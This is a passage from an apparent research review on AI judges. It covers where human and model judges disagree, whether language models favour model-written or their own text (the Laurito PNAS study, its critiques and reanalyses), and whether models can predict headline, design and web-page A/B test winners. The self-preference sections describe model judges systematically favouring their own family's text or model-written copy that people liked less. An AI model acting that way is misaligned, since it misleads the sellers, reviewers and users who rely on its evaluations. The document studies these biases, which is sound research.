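| Has more pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | 50.4% |
| Took less time | 37.4% | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| Used more tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | 64.1% |
| Comes with more files | 64.9% | 71.7% | 67.2% |

On the 500 pairs, people chose reports with more figures and pages more often than the judges did. People also chose the faster analysis more often, although both groups usually chose the slower one. The judges more often chose analyses in which the agent had made more tool calls, such as running code, and their explanations emphasised checks, consistent numbers and statistical support. People and judges differed by only 3 points on word count, so both seem to prefer longer text here too.

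The last column makes the main differences less convincing. A random sample of 500 votes should usually be within about 5 points of the full set, but in this sample people's preference for more pages is 18 points higher and their preference for more figures is 12 points higher. Across all votes, people chose the faster analysis about as often as the judges did on the sample. The 500 pairs may therefore not be typical of the platform, and the judges might have chosen differently on other pairs.

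These findings are correlational, since nobody added figures to a report to see whether it would win. *DSArena* does use a regression across all votes to separate the features, holding the competing models and the other features constant. More figures, more tables and a longer running time were each still associated with odds of winning about 1.6 to 1.7 times as high for a typical difference, but word count no longer had a clear link. The extra figures may have persuaded people, or they may have come with a more thorough analysis. Users were waiting for the results and the judges were not, which could explain why users were more willing to choose the faster option.

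In 37 of the pairs, the three model judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Each judge chose the more correct report in 68 to 78% of these pairs, while people chose it in 41%. The judges themselves decided which report was more correct, and a statistician might have disagreed with them, so the gap may not reflect a difference in priorities.

The disagreements also changed the ranking of the 12 models that wrote the reports. The rank correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. A developer who picked a model from one of these judges' rankings could easily choose one that users like less.

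### Same observations, different priorities

Judges in *JudgeProfile* agreed more about the attributes of responses than about which response was better. The comparisons covered 50,013 pairs of responses and 87 attributes, such as clarity, level of detail and humour. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home workout plans, 8 judges preferred one and 11 preferred the other, but all 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 with a stable opinion found the first more insightful.

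Agreement is below average for some important attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for which was more harmful. So judges sometimes choose different winners because they perceive the responses differently.

The researchers estimated each judge's priorities by finding which weights on the 87 attributes best predicted its choices. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness. The weights are correlational, so they don't show that the model adds up attributes in this way. Even when two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and disagreed on none, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

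The reference labels also reflect different priorities. Longer responses tended to win in a dataset labeled by an AI and to lose in one whose labels came from a benchmark, so no fixed weighting of features could match both.

The team then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the labels in each dataset. Nine datasets used human choices, and eight used AI or benchmark labels. Average agreement on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Without one dataset that had obvious differences in style, the average gain was 4.0 points instead of 5.5. For all four judges on which the team compared the two methods, fitting new weights to 256 labels per dataset helped more than fine-tuning the model on the same labels.

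## Do models favour text written by models more than people do?

Models favoured model-written text more than people did in the best-known test, most clearly for product descriptions. Laurito and colleagues gave models and people a choice between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by GPT-4. Models chose GPT-4's version 89% of the time, and people chose it 36% of the time. The gap was much smaller for paper abstracts and film summaries, where people also leaned towards GPT-4's text. However, only six people judged each kind of text, and the models are now old. Studies of newer models have used other tasks, and their results don't all agree.

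A model can favour model-written text without favouring its own. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to favour text it wrote itself, beyond what the text's quality explains. The difference matters to anyone writing for AI assistants. A seller, for example, needs only one model-written description if all the assistants favour the same prose, but a different one for each assistant if each favours its own.

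### Products, abstracts and films

The final version of the study, published in the journal PNAS in 2025, covers 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each came with a text written by a person, either the shop's description, the paper's abstract or a plot summary from Wikipedia. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote their own version.

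For the products, GPT-4 reduced the shop's description to a list of features without the sales language, and the models wrote new descriptions from that list and the title. For the papers, the models wrote abstracts after reading everything except the original abstract. Laurito and colleagues set a word limit because the models' abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the originals. For the films, the models got only the title and year, so their summaries may differ from Wikipedia's in content as well as style.

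The same five models then had to recommend one of two products, one of two papers for a literature review, or one of two films to buy, with each pair shown in both orders. In an earlier draft of the study, the prompt for products told the model to choose even if the products were "more or less functionally identical". The two products were in fact the same, so only the text and its position could affect the choice.

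| Type of text | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version | People choosing GPT-3.5's version | Models choosing GPT-3.5's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstract | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film summary | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues count a preference for model-written text as bias only to the extent that it is stronger in models than in people. For texts written by GPT-4, the difference is 53 points for products, 17 for abstracts and 12 for films. For film summaries written by GPT-3.5, models show no excess preference.

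### How reliable are the human figures?

The team recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board as the human judges, and six of them judged each type of text. If six people judge equally many pairs, one who always picks the human text, rather than picking it half the time, lowers the group's average rate of choosing the model's text by about 8 points. One or two unusual judges could therefore account for most of the gap on films or abstracts, but not for the 53-point gap on products.

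People and models also had slightly different tasks. People said which item they preferred, or that they had no preference, whereas models had to recommend one. In the earlier draft, the team included the "no preference" answers in the total, which lowers the human percentages. Leaving them out would raise the human figure for GPT-3.5's product descriptions from 29% to 34%. If the published figures were calculated the same way, they overstate the gap by only a few percentage points.

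In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the result shows a bias against people. None of the texts was labelled with its author, so the models may simply have preferred a certain style. The human texts may also have been less polished. If models have learned what makes writing effective, their preference may reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

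*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) answers that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, and that researchers put a lot of work into their abstracts. Its stronger argument is about the human judges. If GPT-4's product descriptions were better in a way that shoppers can see, people should have chosen them more than 36% of the time. Text that is effective with models but not with people is the risk the team set out to study.

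Kulveit and colleagues accept that the models may be reacting to style, but argue that this is still a mistake, because the style of a description is no evidence that the product is better. The cause makes little difference to a seller who uses a model as a proxy for shoppers, since the model would recommend the listing that these human judges liked less. Both sides agree that the question should be studied with more human judges, and more varied ones.

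### Do the models prefer their own text?

The same five models wrote the texts and did the choosing, so the results for each type of text form a table with a row for each writer and a column for each chooser. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used these tables to separate three things that can raise a percentage in them: text that every model tends to choose, a chooser that tends to choose any model-written text, and a chooser that tends to choose its own.

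Suppose the average over the whole table is 70%. GPT-4's texts win 15 points more often than average, whoever is choosing. GPT-4 as a chooser picks model-written text 2 points less often than average, whoever wrote it. When GPT-4 judges its own text, the expected result is then 70 + 15 − 2 = 83%. If the actual result is 88%, the extra 5 points are an own-model premium. In symbols, the share in the cell for writer *i* and chooser *j* is

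y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

where μ is the overall level, a_i is the writer's effect, b_j is the chooser's effect and e_ij is noise. The premium γ applies only when writer and chooser are the same model. In a complete table, γ equals the average of the five cells where a model judges itself minus the average of the other twenty.

| Type of text | Models judging their own text | Models judging other models' text | Own-model premium | p-value |
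|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three | – | – | +0.019 | 0.14 |

To get the p-values, Żatuchin reassigned the choosers' names in all 120 possible ways and recalculated the premium each time. If a model's identity made no difference, the real premium shouldn't be unusually large. For the three tables together, 17 of the 120 assignments gave a premium at least as large as the real one. Of the 15 sets of texts (five writers and three types), four were chosen most often by the model that wrote them, compared with three expected by chance.

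The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 0.05. The upper limit for the true premium is about 0.04, so a smaller one is still possible. The result for films is the least certain, because the chance of detecting a premium of 0.05 there was only 42%. This is partly because GPT-3.5 often gave no clear choice. In three runs with the same film summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 chose those summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time.

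The cells of the table vary about four times as much as they would from chance in single choices alone, so the 21,828 choices provide much less evidence than the same number of independent choices would. A more common analysis, which treats each choice as separate evidence, would have made the combined premium look highly significant and led to a report of self-preference from the same data.

Position bias can also distort a single result, making a model appear to disfavour its own text. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less often than other models chose them. But it picked by position on 72% of those pairs, compared with 26% for the other models. On pairs where the choice followed content, Llama chose its own text 2 points more often than the others did.

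The original finding survives all this. Every one of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, at rates from 77% to 95%. What they share is a taste for model-written product copy, and any preference for their own is at most a small addition. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The calculations use the original team's public data, so others can check them.)

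### What do newer models do?

All five of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies use newer ones but change the task.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether models generally prefer model-written text. They compared 100 papers that researchers had submitted to a machine learning conference with papers that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics. Reviewers built on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all gave the model-written papers higher scores. GPT-5.5 didn't write any of these papers, so self-preference can't explain its scores.

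People disagreed with the model reviewers, preferring the human paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the model-written one in 33.3%. But this check covered only 15 pairs, which Li and colleagues had chosen because the models' scores differed most. Choosing pairs this way selects the models' strongest preferences, so people would probably have seemed less keen than the models on the model-written papers in any case. The model-written papers also contained predicted results rather than results from real experiments, and the team capped the improvements these papers could report at those in the matching human paper.

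In reviews from real conferences, leniency towards weak papers can look like favouritism towards model-written text. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. In one conference's data, reviews that people had written with a model's help scored papers with model-assisted text 0.63 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and papers without it 0.25 points higher. This difference disappeared after the analysis allowed for the quality of the papers, because model-assisted reviews are more lenient on weak papers in general, and weak papers more often contain model-assisted text.

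When judging literary style, models chose model-written text slightly less often than people did. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version for 30 of these styles, and people and models chose whether its passage or the book's better matched the style. When authorship was hidden, 556 people chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time, and 13 models chose it 49.4% of the time.

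This human sample is far larger than the one in the PNAS study, but the task is very different. The choosers judged how well a passage fitted a style, and the human text was a published literary classic in English translation, which the models may have been trained on. So the result shows that a preference for model-written text isn't universal, but we can infer little from it about product descriptions.

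*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested three current models for self-preference. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon (or close relatives, since the study groups models by developer) each wrote one text for each of 30 assignments, 90 in total. The three models then scored the texts' writing quality from 0 to 10. Popov calculated the score each judge would be expected to give its own family's text, based on how strict the judge was and how highly other judges scored that writer.

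| Judge | Extra points for its own family's text |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 |

Gemini gave its own family's text a bonus on all 30 assignments and GPT did so on 29, while Claude marked its own family's text down on 25. These are differences in scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.019 from the five-by-five tables. With only three families, a judge that marked down one rival's text would also seem to favour its own. Still, the results are consistent enough that the lack of self-preference in the 2024 models may not carry over to the newest ones. Popov had no human judges, so we can't tell whether people would share any of these preferences.

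### Does a model favour text because it recognises it?

Models may favour their own text because they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked self-recognition to self-preference in three models that judged summaries, according to Żatuchin's review of the field. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) points out that this link is a correlation. A model's preference for a certain style may shape both how it writes and how it judges, so that it favours its own text regardless of who wrote it.

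Until recently, it was doubtful that most models could recognise their own writing, because two studies had found no consistent ability to do so. Current models can at least tell which company's model wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On texts from eight other developers, it and the other models got no more than 35% right. Desai and colleagues did not test whether models prefer a text once they have identified its author.

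Self-recognition is a poor explanation of the PNAS results because it predicts an extra preference for a model's own text, and the test detected none. A better explanation might be that a model notices when any model, not just itself, wrote a description and favours it for that reason.

Experiments with labels make this unlikely. When Haverals and Martin correctly labelled the passages as human or AI-generated, the models' choice of GPT-4's passage fell from 49.4% to 29.8%. When they swapped the labels, it rose to 64.1%. People's choices shifted in the same direction but less, from 55.3% to 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped ones. More neutral labels produced the same pattern in the models, so their reaction did not depend on the original wording.

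Popov found a weaker effect of the same kind by changing only the filename. All three judges scored a text 0.11 to 0.13 points lower on average when its filename named a model rather than a person. If models treat their own guesses about authorship as they treat labels, recognising a text as model-written should lower the score they give it, but an unstated guess may not work like a label.

A model can also favour its own name. Lehr and colleagues gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to put one of two model names after each. In its public chat interface, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini for 98% of the words. Through the interface for programmers, which didn't identify the model, it did so for 53%. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time. This preference depends on the identity the model has been given, so it can't explain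 a preference among unlabelled texts. It could matter if a listing is labelled with the model that wrote it, although the effect on scores looks small. In Popov's test, Gemini scored its own family's text 0.16 points higher when the text carried that family's name instead of a rival's. For the other two models, the difference was about 0.02 points.

### Familiar or better?

Another explanation is that models favour text they can easily predict. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values for more predictable text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each successive word or word fragment. If the model gives each one a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

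According to Żatuchin's summary, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. A model's own text has low perplexity for that model because it writes by picking likely words. Self-preference would then be one case of a preference for familiar text.

Familiarity would explain the models' shared taste well if they also find one another's prose predictable, which is plausible for models with similar training data. It explains less well why the same models favoured GPT-4's product descriptions so much more often than GPT-3.5's (89% compared with 66%). For familiarity to explain that gap, GPT-4's text would have to be more predictable, and the PNAS study didn't measure predictability.

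The remaining possibility is that the text a model prefers really is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, looked at tasks with checkable answers. Most of the self-preference they found in strong judges was justified, because the judges' own answers were right. Style plays a part as well. In another 2025 study, *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half. (Both results are as Żatuchin reports them.)

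When two texts are of equal quality, models show no general preference for their own. Żatuchin cites a 2026 test of 20 model judges on such pairs, in which eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other model's. The average preference across many judges could therefore be close to zero even if most of them are biased.

Human choice has to be the standard for which product description is better, because there is no answer key. By that standard, quality can't explain the models' preference for GPT-4's product descriptions. It could explain much of their preference for GPT-4's abstracts, which people chose 61% of the time, and its film summaries, which people chose 58% of the time.

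The three explanations lead to different predictions about text that a person wrote in very predictable prose. If models favour the familiar, they should like it. If they favour text they recognise as their own or another model's, they should not, unless they mistake it for a model's. If they favour quality, they should like it only when people do. A test would also need model-written texts that avoid predictable wording, and enough human judges to show what people think of each kind. Each of the studies above varies only one of these factors.

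### When do people prefer the model's version?

People seem most willing to accept a model's help with scientific writing. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers with a background in machine learning three abstracts for the same paper: the authors' original, a version of it edited by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and one that Llama wrote from the full paper. Half of the readers knew which was which, and the rest had to guess.

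Of the 98 guesses, 35 were correct, which is no better than the one in three expected by chance. The table shows estimated average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What readers rated | Original | Edited by the model | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, author unknown | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Clarity, author known | 0.98 | 1.38 | 1.04 |
| Trust, author unknown | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
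| Trust, author known | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Conciseness, author unknown | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Conciseness, author known | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that readers rated the edited abstracts best for clarity, conciseness and trust, but their estimates only partly support this. Both readers who knew that a model had edited a person's text and readers who didn't know the author rated the edited version highest for clarity, though the second group did so only narrowly. Even in the first group, the differences in clarity were not statistically significant. Both groups rated the edited version lowest for conciseness, and only the first group rated it highest for trust.

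Readers also saw all three versions together and picked one, a task closer to the one the models were given. Readers who knew who or what wrote each version strongly preferred the edited abstract. Some of them may have been responding to the idea of a person with a good editor as much as to the text, so this preference isn't directly comparable with one between unlabelled texts. The model's instructions also included a publisher's guidelines for abstracts, which the original authors may not have been following.

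*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts written by people with versions that a model had tried to improve. Raters tended to prefer the model's version, mainly because it was clearer and more exciting. But they preferred the original for a substantial share of the texts and had no clear preference for many others. Raters disagreed about trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the original and others strongly favouring the model's version.

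## Can a model tell which design or headline an audience will choose?

A model's accuracy depends on what the audience is choosing and what the model was trained on. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the headline that drew more clicks in 72% of pairs, and a far smaller model reached 87% after training on the results of earlier tests. A model shown screenshots of web pages did barely better than chance. For app and website designs, two models picked the audience's favourite in 53% and 65% of tasks, compared with roughly 40% for guessing.

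In all of these studies, the model tries to predict an audience's real, recorded choice. Companies did most of the research, and some sell products that the results could help or hurt.

### Which design do users prefer?

In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used 29 preference tests that organisations had run on UXtweak, an online platform for user research. In a preference test, people say which of two or more designs they prefer. These tests had 2,073 participants and 78 tasks, covering app screens, layouts, notifications, illustrations and wording. The team gave GPT-4.1 the same images and instructions, along with a description of the audience, and had it write answers for the whole group, 20 participants at a time.

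GPT-4.1's simulated participants had the same favourite as real participants in 53% of tasks. GPT-5.2 reached 65%, but with only 78 tasks, a 12-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Kuric and colleagues don't report how many designs each task offered, so the chance level is uncertain. GPT-4.1's simulated participants picked 2.59 different designs per task on average, so the tasks offered at least that many on average. If they offered no others, a random guess would be right about 40% of the time, and less often with more options. GPT-4.1 therefore probably did better than guessing, but not by much.

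Even a model that always picked the design the whole audience preferred would get some of these tests wrong, because each test had only about 71 participants. If 55% of the whole audience preferred one of two designs, most people in a sample of 71 would choose the other about one time in five.

All three researchers work at UXtweak's research arm, and two also work at a university. UXtweak runs tests with real people, so it benefits if models can't replace them, although the team declares no competing interests. The team's conclusion that models fail to predict design preferences is too harsh for a score of 65%.

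### Do personas help?

Describing the audience in detail made almost no difference. GPT-4.1's spread of choices differed significantly from the real audience's in 44% of tasks with a detailed description and in 46% with a generic one. Making the model's answers less random also had little effect.

But results got much worse when GPT-4.1 answered as one described person at a time. The simulated individuals mostly chose the same design, so the spread of choices differed from people's in 91% of tasks. When GPT-4.1 answered for the group, it instead spread the votes more evenly than real people did. The opinion surveys showed a similar gap between estimating a group's answers and emulating its members.

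Personas also didn't help with headlines. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) took 190 Upworthy tests with a clear winner and had models rate how likely a reader was to click each headline. Each model answered 30 times as a generic reader and three times as each of ten personas. GPT-4.1 gave the winning headline the highest average rating in 61.7% of tests as a generic reader and in 42.0% with the personas. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 54.8% and 39.1%.

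This is evidence against one panel of ten personas, not against personas in general. In a less controlled comparison of Reddit posts, the panel did better than the generic reader. (Maiorano gives a contact address at Lumytics but says that the test software is independent of any commercial product.)

### Asking a model or training it on clicks

Jung and An compared asking a model which headline an audience would choose with training it on an audience's past choices. They trained on Upworthy headline tests from before October 2014 and evaluated on 2,892 pairs from later tests. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

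| Method | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline got the higher click rate | 57.0% |
| Simple classifier based on words and word pairs, trained on past winners | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar past pairs and their winners | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got the higher click rate | 72.1% |
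| Simple classifier based on sentence meaning, trained on past winners | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on each headline's share of the clicks | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the numbers of views and clicks | 87.4% |

The same 8-billion-parameter model went from 53.7% to 86.5% after training, although about three points of that gain may have come from asking the right question. Size mattered much less than training, since a model 13 times smaller also beat Opus by 11 points. Opus reached only 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs, even with more time to reason and a majority vote over five answers.

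Jung and An work at a company, Sigmine, and may have a commercial interest in showing that such training works. However, they fixed their main comparison in advance, predicting that training on views and clicks would beat training on shares, and reported that the lead of 0.9 points was too small to rule out chance.

### How the training works

To train on shares, Jung and An put up to eight headlines from one test into a prompt, labelled A, B, C and so on, and asked which one readers clicked the most. The target for each headline is its click rate divided by the sum of the click rates. Training then adjusts the model so that its probabilities for the letters come closer to these targets. It does this by reducing

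loss = Σ q_j log(q_j / p_j)

where q_j is the target share of headline *j* and p_j is the model's probability for its letter.

Suppose two headlines had click rates of 1.2% and 0.8%, which gives targets of 0.6 and 0.4. If the model assigns them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the loss is 0.19. The loss falls to 0 when the probabilities match the targets. If labels recorded only the winner, this test would have the same label as one in which the first headline won by 1.2% to 0.1%.

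The other method scores one headline at a time. The model reads the headline and answers "click" or "skip", and the difference between its scores for the two words becomes the headline's score, s_j. Jung and An then predict the click rate as

r_j = σ(α + s_j)

where σ turns any number into a rate between 0 and 1, and α is the appeal of the article itself. Training makes the recorded numbers of views and clicks as probable as possible. Without α, a dull headline on a fascinating story would get credit for the story. Because α is the same for every headline in a test, it never affects which one the model ranks first.

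When click rates are around 1%, as they were at Upworthy, the two methods are mathematically almost the same, which helps explain why their results were so close. Training on wins and losses alone was 1.9 points less accurate than training on views and clicks.

A publisher would need many past tests to match this result. Accuracy was 77.8% with a quarter of the training data (1,884 tests) and 84.5% with half. All the headlines came from one site with one kind of audience, so the trained model may do worse elsewhere.

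Training on behaviour helped less with some other choices. For 200 short videos, a trained model given the title and a description of four frames distinguished the most-liked from the least-liked in 78% of cases, compared with 58% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In predicting which news article a particular reader had clicked, Sonnet did as well as the trained model when both were given the reader's earlier clicks (38.6% and 38.1%, with chance at about 22%). For watch time, no method that used no information about the viewer scored above 56%, with chance at 50%.

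### The question-headline error

At Upworthy, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to headlines without one, with a correlation of −0.17 between having a question mark and winning. Qwen3-8B tended to choose the headlines with question marks, with a correlation of +0.08 between having one and being chosen. The Batman headline from the first section, which ended in "What gives?", is an example. Asking the model which headline got more clicks, instead of which one it would click, didn't remove the error. Training it on clicks did, and the correlation moved to −0.18.

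Opus 5.5 chose against question headlines, as readers did, but the correlation between a headline being a question and Opus choosing it was only −0.07. It is less certain than Jung and An suggest that Opus underrates the penalty, because a predictor that was right 72% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated to headline features, would show a correlation of about −0.08. Opus falls short only against a stricter benchmark, a classifier trained on clicks to which Jung and An added random errors until its accuracy matched Opus's.

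Opus may also have memorized some of the results, since Upworthy published only the winning headlines and the prompt named the site. Jung and An found no sign that Qwen3-8B had memorized winners better than losers, but they didn't check Opus. If Opus did memorize some winners, its 72.1% would overstate how well it predicts winners among new headlines.

### Why do clear-cut pairs raise every score?

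From each Upworthy test, Jung and An took the pair of headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, and used it only if the difference was statistically significant. A third of the later tests had no such pair, so this measure excludes them.

Selecting pairs this way makes the labels more reliable. Suppose two headlines have true click rates of 1.0% and 1.1%, and 3,000 people see each. The better headline will get the higher recorded rate only about 65% of the time, so someone who always knew which was better would score about 65%. If the true rates are 1.0% and 2.0%, the better headline almost always wins, and the same person would score nearly 100%.

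Large differences in clicks may also come from differences in wording that are easier to notice. Even among the selected pairs, Opus was right on 67.3% of the third with the smallest gaps in click rate and 77.5% of the third with the largest. The trained 0.6-billion-parameter model was right on 79.8% and 87.1%, respectively.

The comparison between methods is still fair, because they were all tested on the same pairs. But the 87% figure doesn't apply to an editor picking the best of several headlines. At finding the top headline in a whole test, which had about four headlines on average, the best trained model succeeded 47% of the time, while guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

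### Which web page will win?

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tried the same kind of prediction on 330 tests of commercial web pages. In each test, a site had shown visitors either the original page or a variant and recorded which did better, for example in sales. Gemini 3 Flash compared screenshots of the two pages 16 to 20 times per test, in both orders, and its majority vote was the prediction. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such predictions, and discloses the conflict of interest.

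Cohen's kappa between the predictions and the recorded winners was 0.14, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.25. Among tests with a statistically significant winner, kappa was 0.11, with a range that included 0. A more expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better on 159 tests.

Gemini's raw accuracy would look much better than its kappa of 0.14. The tests came from the case library of an agency that improves websites, and the new variant had won 76% of those with a recorded winner, so always picking the variant would score 76%. If Gemini picked the original page nine percentage points too often, as it did on the 159 tests, its kappa corresponds to a raw accuracy of only about 65%.

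The direct comparison covers just 33 predictions, all unanimous. The variant had won 31 of these tests and the original two. Gemini picked the original six times, wrongly each time, and missed both tests that the original won. It was right on 25 of 33 (75.8%). Always picking the variant would have scored 93.9%. Kappa was −0.10, slightly worse than chance.

Image order can also bias the choice. Dooskin found early on that the judge favoured the second image, so the votes used both orders. *PerceptUI* (2026) reports the same tendency in several models on another set of 300 interface pairs, whose winners came from real tests.

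The task was also hard for people. Dooskin gave 15 practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of such tests, a separate set of 50 pairs. The original had won in half of them and the variant in the other half. Individually, the practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 pairs. The practitioners and the model judged different sets, so their scores don't show which is better.

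### Do judges and labels share the same beliefs?

Dooskin's explanation is that models and web designers have learned the same ideas about what makes a good page, and that these ideas often fail to predict what visitors do. The agency had named a winner in 148 tests where the difference wasn't statistically significant. If those choices partly reflect what the agency expected to win, a model that has learned the same ideas could match them without predicting what visitors do.

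The evidence for this part of the account is weak. Dooskin points out that Gemini agreed less with the reliable labels (kappa 0.11) than with all the labels together (0.14), but this difference is well within the uncertainty. The original page also won less often in the significant tests (20%) than in the others (30%), and this greater skew can lower kappa by itself. And if the agency simply named whichever page was ahead as the winner, its beliefs could affect the labels only through its choice of which tests to publish.

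There is better evidence that the judges share beliefs. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but with the real results at only about 0.2. On the 34 tests where each model's votes were unanimous, the two models always picked the same page. The experts also agreed with one another, at a kappa of 0.53, but matched the results no better than chance.

In one test, all 36 of Gemini's votes across two runs went to a page that led visitors through a series of interactive steps, but a plain sign-up page won by a significant margin. Across the library, predicting each result from how similar changes had done in other tests also worked badly, with a kappa of only 0.02.

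Shared beliefs also explain why extra votes add so little. If the correlation between votes on the same test is ρ, then *n* votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Dooskin found correlations between 0.34 and 0.51, so 16 votes were worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. The 15 experts were worth about 1.8. Mixing votes from the two models barely helped, because both leaned towards the same pages.

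We can still only infer that the models and the experts hold the same beliefs. Dooskin doesn't compare their choices on the same pairs, so they could be making different mistakes.

### Can a model tell when it will be right?

Squoosh's product makes a prediction only when the margin in Gemini's votes is large enough. The margin is the difference between the two pages' votes divided by the total, so a vote of 13 to 3 has a margin of 0.63. Dooskin tried three minimum margins on the 330 tests.

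| Minimum margin | Tests with a prediction | Kappa, all tests | Kappa, significant tests only (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.14 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| 0.6 | 49% | 0.29 | 0.31 (0.03 to 0.56) |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.30 | 0.27 (−0.05 to 0.56) |
| 1.0 (unanimous) | 25% | 0.27 | 0.17 (−0.15 to 0.49) |

Agreement is higher when the model skips the close votes. But on the significant tests, the range excludes 0 only at a margin of 0.6, which Dooskin singled out after seeing the results.

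Dooskin then tried the unanimous rule on 109 tests left out of the earlier analysis. Its 33 predictions had a kappa of −0.10. This is weak evidence, because a reliable answer would need about 140 predictions and the original page had won only two of the 33 tests. Even if the true kappa were 0.30, a sample this small would often fail to show it. The margin of 0.6, which had looked best, has not been tested in this way.

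Unanimous predictions can still be wrong. On all 31 tests where this run and an earlier one were unanimous, the model made the same prediction in both runs, including on tests it got wrong.

### Correcting a model with human data

A model's predictions can still be useful if its errors are regular enough to correct. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026), who work at Amazon, used 67 comparisons from past marketing tests at a large online shop. For each comparison, a model simulated 1,000 customers, based on real customers' profiles, and predicted whether each would click on the old and the new version. A company that runs many such tests would save money if simulations could replace some of them.

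The simulation correctly predicted which version did better in 70% of the comparisons, but Hut and Masoero don't treat this as clear evidence of skill. Always predicting that the new version would win would have been right 57% of the time, and the simulation also tended to predict this. The real results were also noisy, and Hut and Masoero estimate that two runs of the same real test would agree on the better version only 69% of the time.

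The simulation also greatly exaggerated how much difference a new version would make. To correct this, Hut and Masoero simulated customers' behaviour before each test began and compared it with what those customers had really done. They fitted a curve that converted the simulated behaviour into realistic behaviour, then applied it to the simulation of the test itself. On 16 tests, this made the squared error about 77 times smaller.

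This large improvement is weak evidence that the model can choose the winner. The curve preserves the order of the simulated click probabilities, so it mainly shrinks the predicted effects. When most real effects are small, predicting no difference would also give a small squared error.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by three researchers at Spotify, sets out when a correction of this kind gives the right answer. The researcher uses past tests to learn the average human outcome for each value of the model's prediction, and then applies that relationship to the predictions for a new test. This works under two conditions:

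- The model's prediction must capture everything about the two versions that affects people's response, apart from background facts already in the correction.
- The relationship between predictions and human outcomes must be the same in the new test as in the old ones.

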